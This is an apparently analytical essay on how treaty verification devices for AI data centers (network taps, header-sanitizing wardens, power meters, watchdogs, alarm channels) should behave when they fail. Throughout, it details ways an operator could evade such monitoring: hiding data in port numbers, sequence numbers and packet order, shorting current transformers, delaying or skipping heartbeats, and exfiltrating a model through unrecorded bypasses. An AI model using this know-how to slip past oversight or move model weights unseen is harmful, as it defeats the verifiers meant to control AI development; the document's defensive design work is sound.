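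Neither Cankaya's study of taps nor the gateway design by Cankaya and colleagues specifies which way a failed device should fail, but Cankaya's preference for redundant hardware suggests a way to meet both requirements. If two active taps sit on parallel links, each fails closed, and either can carry all the traffic, the service stops only when both are down. A tap in the imaginary facility is down 0.024 percent of the time. Two independent taps would both be down 0.0000058 percent of the time, or about 2 seconds a year. In practice they would share a building, and probably a power supply and a software version, so the real figure would be higher. Even so, this looks like a better first choice than any kind of bypass.

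This is harder to arrange for the Secure Gateway Device, a monitoring device that Cankaya and colleagues propose, because it changes traffic as well as recording it. The device sits just inside the data center, between the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic and the network that distributes it to the servers. A data center might have many of these devices, perhaps one for each cluster of a few thousand chips, in which case a failure would affect only one cluster.

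Inside the device, packets first reach the active warden, which removes places where the operator could hide a message. It puts random values in the header fields that computers can set freely, such as the port number that identifies one end of a connection. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no information. A processor then hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier through a re-timing stage that the operator controls. Passive splitters let each side check the other's components.

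Neither side trusts the other to supply the random values, since whoever chose them could use them to carry messages. So the operator's and the verifier's devices each commit to a value before either reveals it, and the gateway uses a combination of the two. This gives each party another way to stop the traffic, because the supply ends if either side's device breaks or that side switches it off. The design reduces this risk by producing values in bulk in advance. At 10,000 new connections a second, each needing about 6 bytes of random values, a day's supply would take up only about 5 gigabytes. The designers still have to specify what the warden does when the stock runs out.

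If the warden fails and a bypass switch routes traffic around it, unsanitized packets leave the building, and they can carry a lot of hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that choosing between just two port numbers for each connection, at 1,000 connections a second, could encode about 10 megabytes a day, and tens of thousands of ports are available. They expect packet order to be a far bigger channel, since the operator controls all the outgoing connections and can interleave them in any order.

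Switching to the bypass would also break every existing connection, although new ones would work. Suppose a customer's computer opens a connection from port 5000. The warden replaces the port number with a random one, say 41,873, and records the pair in a table. When the server replies to port 41,873, the warden changes the number back to 5000. If the bypass takes over mid-connection, the reply goes to port 41,873 on the customer's computer, where no program is waiting for it. These broken connections remove part of the commercial argument for failing open.

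A standby gateway would have the same problem unless it kept a live copy of the table. This seems feasible, since Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 200 bytes per connection, so a table of 200,000 connections would take up only 40 megabytes. But the two gateways would need a link to copy the table, and the parties would have to monitor that link as well.

The same difficulty arises with any inline device that does more than record. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a device at the edge of each group of chips that limits how much traffic can pass in a given interval. If a bypass switch routed traffic around the device, the limit would no longer apply.

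### A bypass that still records

Giving the bypass path its own passive splitter and recorder could avoid having to either cut the link or let traffic leave unrecorded. If the active tap failed, traffic would flow around it and the verifier would still receive hashes. This design is an inference from the published proposals, and neither Cankaya nor the gateway paper recommends it. It would use familiar parts, since Cankaya already suggests passive taps on either side of the verifier's active tap so that the operator can check that the verifier isn't altering the traffic.

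The verifier would keep the record but lose the sanitizing. The effect of that loss depends on how much an operator could hide in the headers. Most internet connections begin with each computer choosing a 32-bit starting number. These numbers are supposed to look random, so an observer can't distinguish a genuine one from part of an encrypted message. Cankaya's rough estimates assume 10,000 requests a second at a site with 100,000 chips. If each request opened a new connection, the data center's starting numbers could carry 320 kilobits a second, or about 3.5 gigabytes during a 24-hour repair. Copying out a 1-terabyte model that way would take about 290 days, compared with 80 seconds through an unrecorded 100-gigabit-per-second bypass.

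A day without header sanitizing could let out 3.5 gigabytes. Much more could leave inside the model's answers even with a working gateway. On the worst-case assumptions of Cankaya and colleagues, a site of this size could leak about 20 megabits a second that way. Until researchers close that channel, a day without sanitizing adds little to what an operator could already smuggle out. Packet order may be an exception. A recorder that stored the order and timing of packets could preserve the evidence, but the verifier might not be able to prove that an odd sequence was a message. Even so, 3.5 gigabytes is plenty for a set of instructions or the results of a small secret experiment.

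A splitter on the bypass path alone takes no light from the link in normal operation, but its recorder receives nothing for months at a time, so a fault there could go unnoticed until the emergency. If the splitter is on the main link, ahead of the switch, its recorder runs all the time and the verifier can compare its hashes with those from the active tap. The link then permanently loses some light, which links that leave the building should tolerate more easily because transceivers made for long distances tend to have larger loss budgets. The recorder also needs its own power supply, or the failure that disables the tap will probably disable the recorder too.

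The switch could then use the recorded bypass only while the second recorder was producing hashes, and otherwise fail closed by cutting the link. This would make the switch the most sensitive component, because whoever controls it can choose between a recorded path and an outage. Both parties would want to inspect it, and the verifier would need to know its position at all times.

### What engineers have built

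Most of the parts are already on the market. Stock exchanges use taps built on programmable chips to record and timestamp every packet, and Cankaya reports that such devices run at 10 to 400 gigabits a second and that the German exchange has installed dozens of them. A German manufacturer also makes a network card that is based on a programmable chip and approved for NATO secrets. These are encouraging precedents for speed and for producing evidence that can be relied on in a dispute. They are less useful as precedents for handling failure, since an exchange that runs both the trading network and the taps can decide for itself what to do when a tap breaks.

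Taps for verifying AI are at the pilot stage. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* credits two groups with prototypes that use physical taps, Ulyssean in 2025 and the hardware firm Amodo in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with a method for re-running the AI's work to check that the recorded outputs are genuine. Separately, Amodo is working on tap design and packet hashing.

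Amodo has been less optimistic about the field as a whole. It reviewed the engineering needed for *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for how the United States and China could slow AI development and check each other's compliance. According to *Fides*, an open-source software project that responds to the review, Amodo graded 17 areas of work and rated only four as active, with six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. (These add up to 18, so one of the counts must be wrong.) The areas not started included bandwidth limits and new types of tap, while wardens against side channels were not on track. *Fides* simulates a packet-hashing tap in software, but leaves out passive optical taps, their installation and physical security because a software project can't test them.

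The simple recording tap is further along in development than the warden, whose failure is harder to handle. The next useful experiments would be cheap. Experimenters could turn off the power to a tap on a working rack, freeze its hashing while it continues to forward packets, or unplug a monitor leg, then time the effects on the link and the record. They could try this in Amodo's pilot or on a testbed that Lucid Computing runs on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including the failures.

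## Power meters and other sensors that run on their own supply

A broken power meter is much less likely than a broken tap to stop a data center, because the current in a large circuit doesn't usually pass through the meter. The operator loses little when a meter fails open. It is harder to keep the readings going through a power cut and to decide how much missing readings matter.

### Why the load survives a dead meter

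A current transformer is an iron ring that fits around a power cable and is wound with a coil of wire called the secondary. The alternating current in the cable produces a much smaller current in the secondary, in a fixed ratio. If the ratio is 200 to 1, a cable carrying 1,000 amps sends 5 amps to the meter. If the meter's electronics fail, the cable still carries 1,000 amps.

Unplugging the meter is more dangerous. While the secondary has a closed path, its current creates a magnetic field that nearly cancels the cable's. If a technician leaves the secondary open, nothing opposes the cable's field, and the voltage across the open ends can reach thousands of volts. That could kill the technician or start a fire, which might stop the load. Installers fit a shorting link, a metal bar or switch that can join the two ends of the secondary. The technician closes it before removing the meter so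 that the current circulates harmlessly.

The shorting link also gives an operator an easy way to hide power use from the meter. Closing it while the meter is connected diverts most of the current away from the meter, so its reading drops almost to zero. The link should sit inside a sealed box, preferably with a sensor that records when anyone moves it.

A Rogowski coil is a loop of wire around a cable that produces a small voltage when the current in the cable changes. It has no iron core and is safe to unplug. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The cables carry direct current, and the coil responds only to variations faster than 34 cycles a second. It therefore picks up the pattern of the chip's work but not the average current, and it cannot distinguish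 a steady current from no current.

A meter also needs the voltage to calculate power, and it usually gets this through fuses. If one of the three fuses on a three-phase supply blows, the meter typically misses a third of the load, which is harder to notice than a dead meter. A feeder (a cable supplying one part of the site) drawing 10 megawatts would appear to draw 6.7.

A direct-connected meter, like the one in most houses, carries the load current through its own terminals. Current usually keeps flowing if the electronics fail, but a burnt terminal can interrupt it, and some models contain a switch that can disconnect the load. Replacing the meter also means interrupting the supply or installing a bypass. These meters are rarely rated for more than about 320 amps or a few hundred volts, and a 10-megawatt feeder at 11,000 volts carries about 525 amps, so a data center would use them only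 on small circuits. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the unit that distributes power to each server. They add that precise readings for single chips might require an extra part between each chip and its power supply. A site would need thousands of these parts, and each could stop a chip by failing, a risk that a clamp around the cable avoids.

### What an independent supply protects against

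A meter that runs on power from the feeder it measures stops reporting when that feeder loses power. A dead feeder can't power any chips, but large data centers usually have more than one feed, plus backup generators, so an operator could switch off one feeder and run the same chips from another source. A meter on the other source would show the increase. Without one, the verifier learns only that one circuit has stopped reporting. Baker and colleagues suggest inspections to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

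A meter with its own supply wouldn't reveal a hidden generator, but it would keep reporting zeros, so the verifier could tell a circuit with no load from one with no working meter. It would also keep recording if the operator cut the meter's normal supply but left the feeder on.

A power meter with its own supply is most useful when the chips should be off, as under the draft treaty's power-off rule. A verifier would then want a continuous record of readings near zero, which a meter running on the disconnected circuit could not provide. A power meter can also show whether the chips are still working when a tap fails closed and cuts the site's outside links, so the meter and the tap need separate supplies.

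### Batteries, storage and clocks

Nuclear inspectors have long used equipment that keeps working through power cuts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it leaves cameras in their facilities between inspections. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes a portable camera that runs for up to 100 days on batteries, and a system of up to six cameras that runs for about 48 hours without outside power. A battery-powered neutron detector can collect data for more than eight weeks.

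A power meter's battery only has to last until a technician arrives. If the meter and its memory draw 5 watts, running them for 48 hours takes 0.24 kilowatt-hours, or a few laptop batteries' worth. Running them for 100 days would take 12 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a home storage battery holds. A 48-hour battery seems enough if repairs take 24 hours.

The meter should also store its readings and upload them later, as the IAEA's newer cameras can do with images. A broken data line would then delay the evidence without creating a monitoring gap. The meter would need to sign or hash the readings as it stores them, so nobody could alter them unnoticed before the upload. Baker and colleagues suggest avoiding remote transmission by having inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does.

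A facility meter that takes 20 readings a second at 8 bytes each needs only 1.4 gigabytes to store 100 days of data. A probe on a single chip can produce far more. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled 10 million times a second, which at 2 bytes a sample makes 1.7 terabytes a day. Keeping only one sample in 256 would reduce this to about 7 gigabytes a day, and they found that doing so barely affected their results.

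The meter should also measure its clock error when it reconnects. An ordinary quartz clock might drift by 20 parts per million, or nearly three minutes in 100 days, which is enough to confuse a verifier trying to match a change in power with a tap's record.

Clocks can also fail in ways their designers didn't foresee. *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment* (Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues) describes IAEA cameras that changed the dates and times on their images and lost their settings. The designer suspected a timing circuit and released a fix in December 1999, but the same faults reappeared within months. In August 2000, testers reproduced the faults by bombarding a camera with neutrons, which can corrupt data in chips. The IAEA had installed cameras in places with high neutron levels, but its specifications hadn't covered radiation.

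Neutrons shouldn't be much of a problem in a data center, but electrical noise could be. In later tests, the camera system kept working through rapid voltage pulses of 750 volts but not 900. Switching heavy electrical equipment can cause these pulses, so engineers should test treaty meters in a working data center's electrical rooms before anyone relies on them.

### Working out a missing reading

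If a meter fails anyway, the verifier may be able to work out the missing reading from the other meters. Suppose a site has one meter on its 100-megawatt supply and ten more on feeders that carry 10 megawatts each. If one feeder meter fails, the site meter still reads 100 megawatts and the other nine feeder meters add up to 90, so the unmetered feeder is carrying about 10.

If every meter is accurate to 0.5 percent of its reading, the site meter could be off by 0.5 megawatts and each feeder meter by 0.05. Independent errors partly cancel, giving a combined uncertainty of:

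√(0.5² + 9 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.52 megawatts

In the worst case, the errors are all in the same direction and add up to 0.5 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.95 megawatts. The table converts these figures into numbers of chips, assuming each chip and its supporting equipment use 1.4 kilowatts.

| Dead meters | What the verifier can work out | Uncertainty if errors are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Each feeder's load | 0.05 MW (36 chips) | 0.05 MW (36 chips) |
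| One feeder meter | That feeder's load | 0.52 MW (370 chips) | 0.95 MW (680 chips) |
| Two feeder meters | Only their combined load | 0.52 MW (370 chips) | 0.90 MW (640 chips) |
| The site meter | The site's total load | 0.16 MW (110 chips) | 0.50 MW (360 chips) |
| The site meter and one feeder meter | Neither load | – | – |

Subtraction is about ten times less precise than the failed feeder meter was, mainly because a 0.5 percent error in the whole site's reading is large compared with one feeder's load. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 370 chips would need 19 hours to perform 10^22 operations, the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, and 78 days to reach its ban threshold of 10^24. A reconstructed reading can therefore rule out a large secret training run during a day's repair, but not a small experiment.

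Real sites also lose power in the transformers and cables between the meters. A loss of 1 percent would be 1 megawatt, which is more than the worst-case error. The verifier should record the usual difference between the site meter and the sum of the feeder meters while all the meters are working. If that difference has stayed within 0.1 megawatts of its usual value for months, correcting for it would also remove most of the meters' constant errors, and the uncertainty might fall to around 0.1 megawatts.

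Measuring the heat carried away by cooling water is another way to check the load. The IAEA verifies the power of some research reactors this way, using the water's flow and temperature. If all the heat from a 10-megawatt feeder left in one water loop, a heat meter accurate to 2 percent would give the load to within 0.2 megawatts, which is more accurate than simple subtraction. If none of these methods is available, the treaty could substitute a deliberately pessimistic figure for the missing reading.

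### What power readings reveal about computing

Even if a verifier knows a site's power draw to within 0.5 percent, its estimate of the site's computing will be much less precise, because the energy needed for one operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, with most of the variation coming from the number format. An operator can do its declared work with little energy, let the verifier assume it took more, and use the difference for secret work.

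Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much secret work a power meter would fail to rule out if the verifier could also check the format of the declared work. They express it as a fraction β of everything the chip could do in that format. If the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, their measurements give approximately:

β = the smaller of 2.13*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The first expression is the energy limit, which rises with *h* because more declared work gives secret work more cover. The second is the time limit, which falls as declared work takes up more of the chip. It contains a 2 because secret work could use a format that runs twice as fast. The two limits meet when *h* is 0.42 and β is 1.16. At that point, secret work could fill all the time declared work leaves free, and the meter would not expose it.

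An operator might not be able to reach this worst case. In actual runs, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity. They also show that extra checks and assumptions could reduce the bound to 5.9 percent, but the verifier would have to know the chip's clock speed, which nobody has a deployable way to observe, and assume that the hidden work resembles the AI workloads they measured. They tested individual chips and don't offer a bound for a whole facility. If the same 5.9 percent applied to a whole site, it would still be more than ten times the uncertainty from reconstructing one feeder's reading, which is about 5 percent of that feeder's load but only 0.5 percent of the site's. Losing one feeder meter therefore adds little to the verifier's existing uncertainty about the site's total computing.

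Power data are more useful for identifying the kind of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that classifying a chip's activity from its power use would probably be difficult. Recent measurements on single chips are more encouraging. Gargiulo and Kulp distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector using only recordings of permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

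Kimpson also found that such a detector can fail while the sensor is working. The verifier sets the alarm threshold using recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training. If a replacement sensor needed a new reference recording, the operator would have another chance to slip training into it, unless the verifier supervised the recording.

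A meter for the whole facility may also be able to detect training. The chips in a large training job alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) searched simulated data for this rhythm and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Their method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over half a second or less, so a billing meter that reports every 15 minutes would be too slow. An operator could smooth out the rhythm with energy storage, and the verifier would then need a meter between the storage and the chips.

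### Power gaps and network gaps

A gap in power readings usually matters less than a gap in network records. A training run that lasts for weeks will still have its rhythm when the meter comes back, and five more minutes of data may be enough to find it. Even with the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, 87 percent of simulated runs were detectable within a day. But a stolen or secretly trained model can leave through an unmonitored link in 80 seconds, and no later reading will show that it did. Network records also contain what Cankaya and colleagues call raw evidence of compute use, which the verifier can later check against the declared work, while a power reading gives only a total and a pattern.

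A dead power meter should therefore fail open, particularly if the verifier can reconstruct its readings. The main exception is a short job that fits inside the gap. The 200,000-chip site could perform 10^24 operations in three and a half hours, and if every power meter were down during that time, later readings would not reveal the job. Losing the network records at the same time would be much worse, because the verifier would then have no independent evidence of whether the chips were running.

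### Cameras and enclosure sensors

Cameras and electronic seals can show whether anyone has interfered with the meters. These devices don't carry power or traffic, so the facility keeps running when they fail. Like meters, they need batteries. Cameras also need light, and the IAEA has battery-powered lamps for this purpose.

One of the IAEA's electronic seals sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fiber about eight times a second and records every time the loop opens. If someone breaks into its case, the seal erases the secret keys that authenticate its data. A separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, ensures that the seal always has enough power to do this.

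If a camera fails, a verifier can't reconstruct the missing images by subtraction, and an inspector might have to recheck everything the camera was covering. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA therefore often uses two devices that don't fail in the same way, such as a seal and a camera. An AI verifier could do the same by sealing each meter's enclosure and pointing a camera at it, with a separate battery for each device.

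## Noticing a dead sensor: heartbeats, watchdogs and alarms

A battery keeps a sensor running through a power cut, but every sensor breaks eventually, and the verifier may be on another continent when it does. Engineers can build a sensor to send an alarm when it fails or to send regular reports while it works. Regular reports are much safer because a dead sensor can't send an alarm.

### Reports that have to keep coming

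A device can send an alarm as it fails only if its power supply, processor and data line still work, and most faults disable at least one of these. A device that reports every 100 milliseconds needs the same parts, but if any of them fails, the reports stop and the verifier notices. An operator could block a failure alarm by unplugging the device's cable, but if the device reports regularly, unplugging it sets off an alarm.

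This works only if nobody can forge the missing reports. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has developed arms control sensors that address this problem. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) lists their principles. Each sensor signs its data at the source with a secret key, every message carries a counter that goes up by one, and the enclosure destroys the key if someone tampers with it. Without the key, an operator can't forge reports. The counter exposes missing messages and prevents the operator from passing off an old message as new.

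The verifier also has to be sure whose signature it is checking. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes a weakness in an earlier Sandia monitor, which sent inspectors its public key (the part used to check signatures) over the operator's own network. An operator who got past the encryption could substitute its own key and sign forged messages. Under a treaty, such an operator could destroy a tap and keep sending signed reports that it was working. Sandia fixed this by having a device under the inspectors' control certify each monitor's key before the monitor goes into service.

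Even genuine reports can be out of date. Because clocks drift, the verifier has to tolerate reports that fall behind schedule. At the drift assumed earlier for a power meter's clock, an operator who delayed reports as much as this tolerance allowed would have about ten minutes of unsent reports after a year. The operator could then disable the tap and send these at the normal rate, and ten minutes is more than enough time to copy out a 1-terabyte model. To prevent this, the verifier can occasionally send the tap a random number that must appear in its next report. Harris's *Station state-of-health monitoring with the Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS)* describes monitoring software with separate displays for missing data, timeliness and lag, and treaty software should separate them too.

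In the tap designs, hash commitments can serve as the regular reports only if they arrive on a schedule. Cankaya and colleagues leave open how many packets each hash should cover, but use 150 in one example. At that setting, a full 100-gigabit link carrying 200-byte packets would produce a hash every 2.4 microseconds. A link carrying ten packets a second would produce one every 15 seconds, and an idle link would produce none and so would look the same as a dead tap. Cankaya suggests sending hashes in batches at fixed intervals, to stop a dishonest tap from hiding messages in their timing. If the tap also sent a signed, empty batch whenever there was no traffic, the batches would work as a heartbeat.

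The radio and acoustic sensors that send only alarms need a heartbeat as well. The operator may object that a dishonest sensor could skip reports on purpose to send a coded message. Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault can leak one bit, and proposes an agreed budget for faults, but the timing of a fault can leak more. With 864,000 reports a day, choosing which one to skip conveys about 20 bits, so 13 skipped reports could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. With hourly reports, each skip conveys less than 5 bits. A sensor that doesn't need to report quickly should therefore report less often.

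### How a watchdog timer works

A watchdog timer is a countdown that a healthy device keeps resetting. In a tap, it might work like this:

1. **Reset.** The tap hashes a batch of traffic, signs the report and sends it. Then it sets the timer back to 300 milliseconds.
2. **Expiry.** If the tap hangs, it stops resetting the timer, which runs down to zero.
3. **Restart.** A separate circuit turns the tap off and on again and records that it did so.
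4. **Escalation.** If the tap recovers, its next report includes the number of restarts. If the timer expires three times in ten minutes, the circuit gives up, switches to a spare if there is one and requests a repair.

The chip has to reset the watchdog timer at the end of the whole job. If another part of the chip resets the timer on its own schedule, it may keep doing so long after the hashing has stopped. The watchdog also needs its own clock and power supply, and the message counter has to keep its value through a restart. If the counter went back to zero, the verifier couldn't tell a restarted tap from an operator replaying old reports.

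A watchdog inside the tap is no help if someone cuts the report line or removes the whole box. The verifier's receiver therefore needs its own watchdog, which raises an alarm if too many of the reports due every 100 milliseconds are missing.

### Quick detection and false alarms

Suppose the receiver raises an alarm after three missed reports. If the recorder on a passive tap dies just after sending a report, then at 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second:

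- time to the third miss: 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 seconds
- traffic unrecorded by then: 0.3 × 12.5 = 3.75 gigabytes

That is well under 1 percent of a 1-terabyte model, but it is enough for a small language model with 7 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. The time reports take to reach the receiver adds to the delay.

The table shows what happens with other settings. It assumes, as in the earlier bypass example, that a healthy device loses one report in 10,000 at random, and counts the false alarms from all 300 taps in the imaginary facility.

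| Interval between reports | Misses before an alarm | Longest delay | Traffic unrecorded by then | False alarms at the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1 | 0.1 s | 1.25 GB | 26,000 a day |
| 100 ms | 2 | 0.2 s | 2.5 GB | 2.6 a day |
| 100 ms | 3 | 0.3 s | 3.75 GB | 1 in 11 years |
| 1 s | 3 | 3 s | 37.5 GB | 1 in about 100 years |
| 10 s | 3 | 30 s | 375 GB | 1 in about 1,000 years |

The last column makes three misses at 100 milliseconds look better than it is, because real losses come in bursts. If each tap's report line dropped out for half a second once a month, the site would have about ten false alarms a day at any of the 100-millisecond settings. At one-second intervals, the same dropout would lose at most one report and cause no alarm under a three-miss rule. Frequent reports therefore make more sense for a watchdog on a short cable inside the building, and slower ones for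 an alarm to a distant capital. If the tap stores its reports and resends any that were lost, the verifier can confirm later that the recording never stopped.

Detecting a fault in 0.3 seconds also helps little if the restart takes 30 seconds, because with a passive tap, 375 gigabytes would pass unrecorded during the restart.

If an alarm requires three consecutive missed reports, an operator could interrupt the tap for two reports out of every three, and two thirds of the traffic might go unrecorded without triggering it. Kimpson's detector, which looks for hidden training in a chip's supply current, raises an alarm when three of the last five readings look suspicious. Applied to missing reports, the same rule would catch this pattern, and a daily total of missing reports would catch less frequent interruptions.

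False alarms also increase with the number of sensors. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. One alarm is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but if 200,000 chips had such detectors and the rate held, inspectors would get about 23,000 false alarms an hour.

### Devices that are alive but blind

A heartbeat shows that a device is running, but not that it is measuring anything. If the fiber to a recorder comes loose, the recorder can keep sending signed, empty batches exactly on time. A clamp that has fallen off its cable reads zero, just as it would on a cable with no current. If the part of a meter that digitizes the signal freezes, the meter may keep reporting its last good value indefinitely.

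Some of these faults are easy to spot in the reports. Real traffic almost never produces the same hash twice, so repeated hashes suggest that the recorder is hashing a frozen buffer. Real power readings always vary slightly, so a constant reading also suggests a fault. To reveal a loose fiber, the recorder could add one bit to each report showing whether it detects light. An exact light level would be more informative, but the operator couldn't recompute it and might suspect it carried a hidden message.

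Detection software can fail silently too. Kimpson trains his detector on one set of recordings of permitted work and sets its alarm threshold from another. In one test he left idle periods out of the first set but included them in the second, a mistake an honest inspector could easily make. The detector scored the idle periods as so abnormal that the threshold rose, and it then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work.

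Kimpson proposes running known training and checking that the detector flags it. The working detector flagged all of this training, while the blinded one flagged only 0.17 percent. But the test signal has to resemble what a cheater would do. The detector that missed hidden training because of 90 seconds of contamination still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so it would have passed a test that used only undisguised training.

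A power meter is simple to test. A technician can loop a spare wire ten times through the iron ring of the current transformer. If 10 amps flow through the wire, in step with the current in the main cable, the meter's reading should rise by 100 amps. A timer could switch on this test current at random moments, so that an operator couldn't reconnect a disabled meter just for the test.

Testing a tap takes longer. The verifier can send a known packet across the link, but can't tell from a hash of 150 packets whether the test packet was among them. To find out, the verifier has to challenge that batch in the sealed checking facility. This could take minutes or hours, but it tests everything from the fiber to the stored data. The test packet should look like ordinary traffic. Otherwise, the operator could pass only the test packets to the recorder.

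Cankaya's memory challenges could serve as test packets. The verifier asks a server for a random piece of the data it is supposed to hold, and times the answer to check that the data isn't coming from another machine. Nobody has yet shown that this timing can distinguish between servers across a network, but the timing doesn't matter for testing the tap, which only has to hash the question and the answer like any other traffic.

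Sensors can also check each other. Two recorders on the same link should produce identical hashes, and a feeder that suddenly draws 10 megawatts is suspicious if the taps on the chips it supplies show no traffic. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's page *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists 2026 research on "differential fuzz testing" of radiation detectors, which generally means giving two devices the same odd inputs and looking for differences in their responses. Such comparisons work best between different designs, since two copies of the same faulty software will produce matching results.

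In Cankaya's design, the operator would probably notice a blind tap first, because it recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap leaks nothing. A treaty could require the operator to report any mismatch, but the verifier shouldn't rely on that.

### What the watchdog may switch

When a watchdog detects a fault, it can raise an alarm, restart the sensor, engage a bypass or halt the facility's work. The more disruptive the action, the less a watchdog should be able to take it on its own.

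| Action | Harm if triggered by mistake | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | Someone checks a healthy device | Automatic |
| Restart the sensor | Several seconds without a record | Automatic, with a limit on restarts |
| Engage a bypass | Traffic may leave unrecorded | Automatic, but only onto a path with a working recorder |
| Halt the facility's work | Hours of lost training | People, following an agreed procedure |

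Restarts need a limit because an operator might learn to trigger them. Three 30-second restarts would leave enough unrecorded time to send out a 1-terabyte model.

Control of a halt is the hardest to assign, because an operator could decline to use it and a verifier could use it to shut down a rival's data center and blame a sensor. Cankaya lists sabotage of the operator's cluster among the attacks that a tap design has to prevent.

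The watchdog should raise an alarm but not stop the facility by itself, even though letting it decide might seem fairer because it belongs to neither side's chain of command. If it could stop the facility, so could anyone able to break a sensor. False alarms would also waste work. If ten half-second dropouts a day each stopped a training job that saved its state hourly, the site would lose about five hours of work a day. The operator would then press for a less sensitive watchdog, which would give the verifier worse information. Both sides can accept a sensitive alarm if it doesn't stop anything by itself.

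Separating detection from the halt also makes an operator's refusal visible. The verifier can't force a stop, but if the agreement calls for one and the operator carries on, working power meters will show that the chips are still running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a similar separation. Its power-off rule takes effect when the treaty's technical body, rather than a sensor, judges that verification is no longer good enough.

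The drawback is that a 100-gigabit link can carry 7.5 terabytes if people take ten minutes to respond to an alarm. Links to the outside world therefore need an exception, in which a tap that can no longer hash stops forwarding automatically. A saboteur could still trigger this kind of halt, but it stops only one link. Inside the compute fabric, a few minutes' delay matters much less, so people can make the decision.

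### The alarm channel

A sensor that detects its own fault still has to get an alarm out of a building that the operator controls. Cankaya's 2026 system overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists a secure alarm channel as an open research question. Cankaya considers a case in which two processors, one trusted by each side, disagree about the same traffic, and asks what channel could alert the verifier if a hostile state wanted to block the alert.

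Regular reports solve part of the problem. If every signed report includes one bit for "normal" or "fault", the operator can't hide a fault without removing a numbered report, and the verifier will notice the gap. But a rigged sensor could use that bit to leak data, at up to 10 bits a second if it reports every 100 milliseconds. The operator would therefore want to count fault reports against the agreed budget, along with skipped reports.

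If all 300 taps stop reporting at once, the cause could be a blackout, a cable cut by a digger, or an operator with something to hide. Cankaya asks whether the verifier should have some kind of proxy in or near the facility. A receiver there could collect reports over a short fiber that both sides can inspect, and store them if the long-distance line failed. It would also help locate the fault, because a break outside the building wouldn't stop reports from reaching the receiver.

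The receiver would still have to contact its own government over lines on the operator's territory. An inspector with a satellite phone could avoid those lines, but the operator would then have to accept a rival's transmitter near its most valuable secrets.

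## Telling an accident from a failure someone caused

An alarm that reaches the verifier shows when and where a fault occurred, but not why. The tap may have worn out. The operator may have disabled it to work unobserved, or the verifier's government may have disabled it to shut down a rival's data center.

### Who gains from each failure

The failure rule affects whom the verifier should suspect when a device breaks. An operator has an obvious reason to break a device that fails open, but breaking one that fails closed would cut off the operator's own customers. A verifier or third party that wants the facility stopped gains when a device fails closed.

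Motive is weak evidence, though. An operator who dislikes a fail-closed rule might stage outages to make the rule look unworkable, or to accuse the verifier of sabotage and leave the agreement. A third country that wants the agreement to collapse could break fail-open sensors and let the operator take the blame. Equipment can also break by accident even when one party has a lot to gain from the fault.

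### A check that an attacker can block

Web browsers have faced a similar problem for years. A secure website has a certificate, a signed file that confirms the site's identity. If someone steals the site's secret key, the company that issued the certificate can revoke it. Browsers used to check for revocation by querying the issuer's server during the visit, and their designers had to decide what the browser should do if the server didn't respond. A browser that rejects the certificate hard-fails, which is equivalent to fail-closed, and one that accepts it soft-fails, which is equivalent to fail-open.

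The major browsers chose to soft-fail, which means they accept a certificate when they can't check whether it has been revoked. Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome, explained why in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), on his blog ImperialViolet. Issuers' servers sometimes go down, and hotel Wi-Fi often blocks them until the guest logs in. But an attacker who can intercept a victim's connection to a website can usually block the check too, and the browser then accepts the stolen certificate. Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", which is worthless even if it works 99 percent of the time. A treaty tap could be much more reliable than that and still miss a violation if it failed while the violation was taking place.

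Hard-fail would have given attackers a different target, the issuers' servers. Langley argued in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that if every browser insisted on an answer, an attacker could take down large numbers of websites by taking down one issuer's server. The issuers might not be able to afford to defend against such attacks. A fail-closed tap gives saboteurs the same kind of opportunity.

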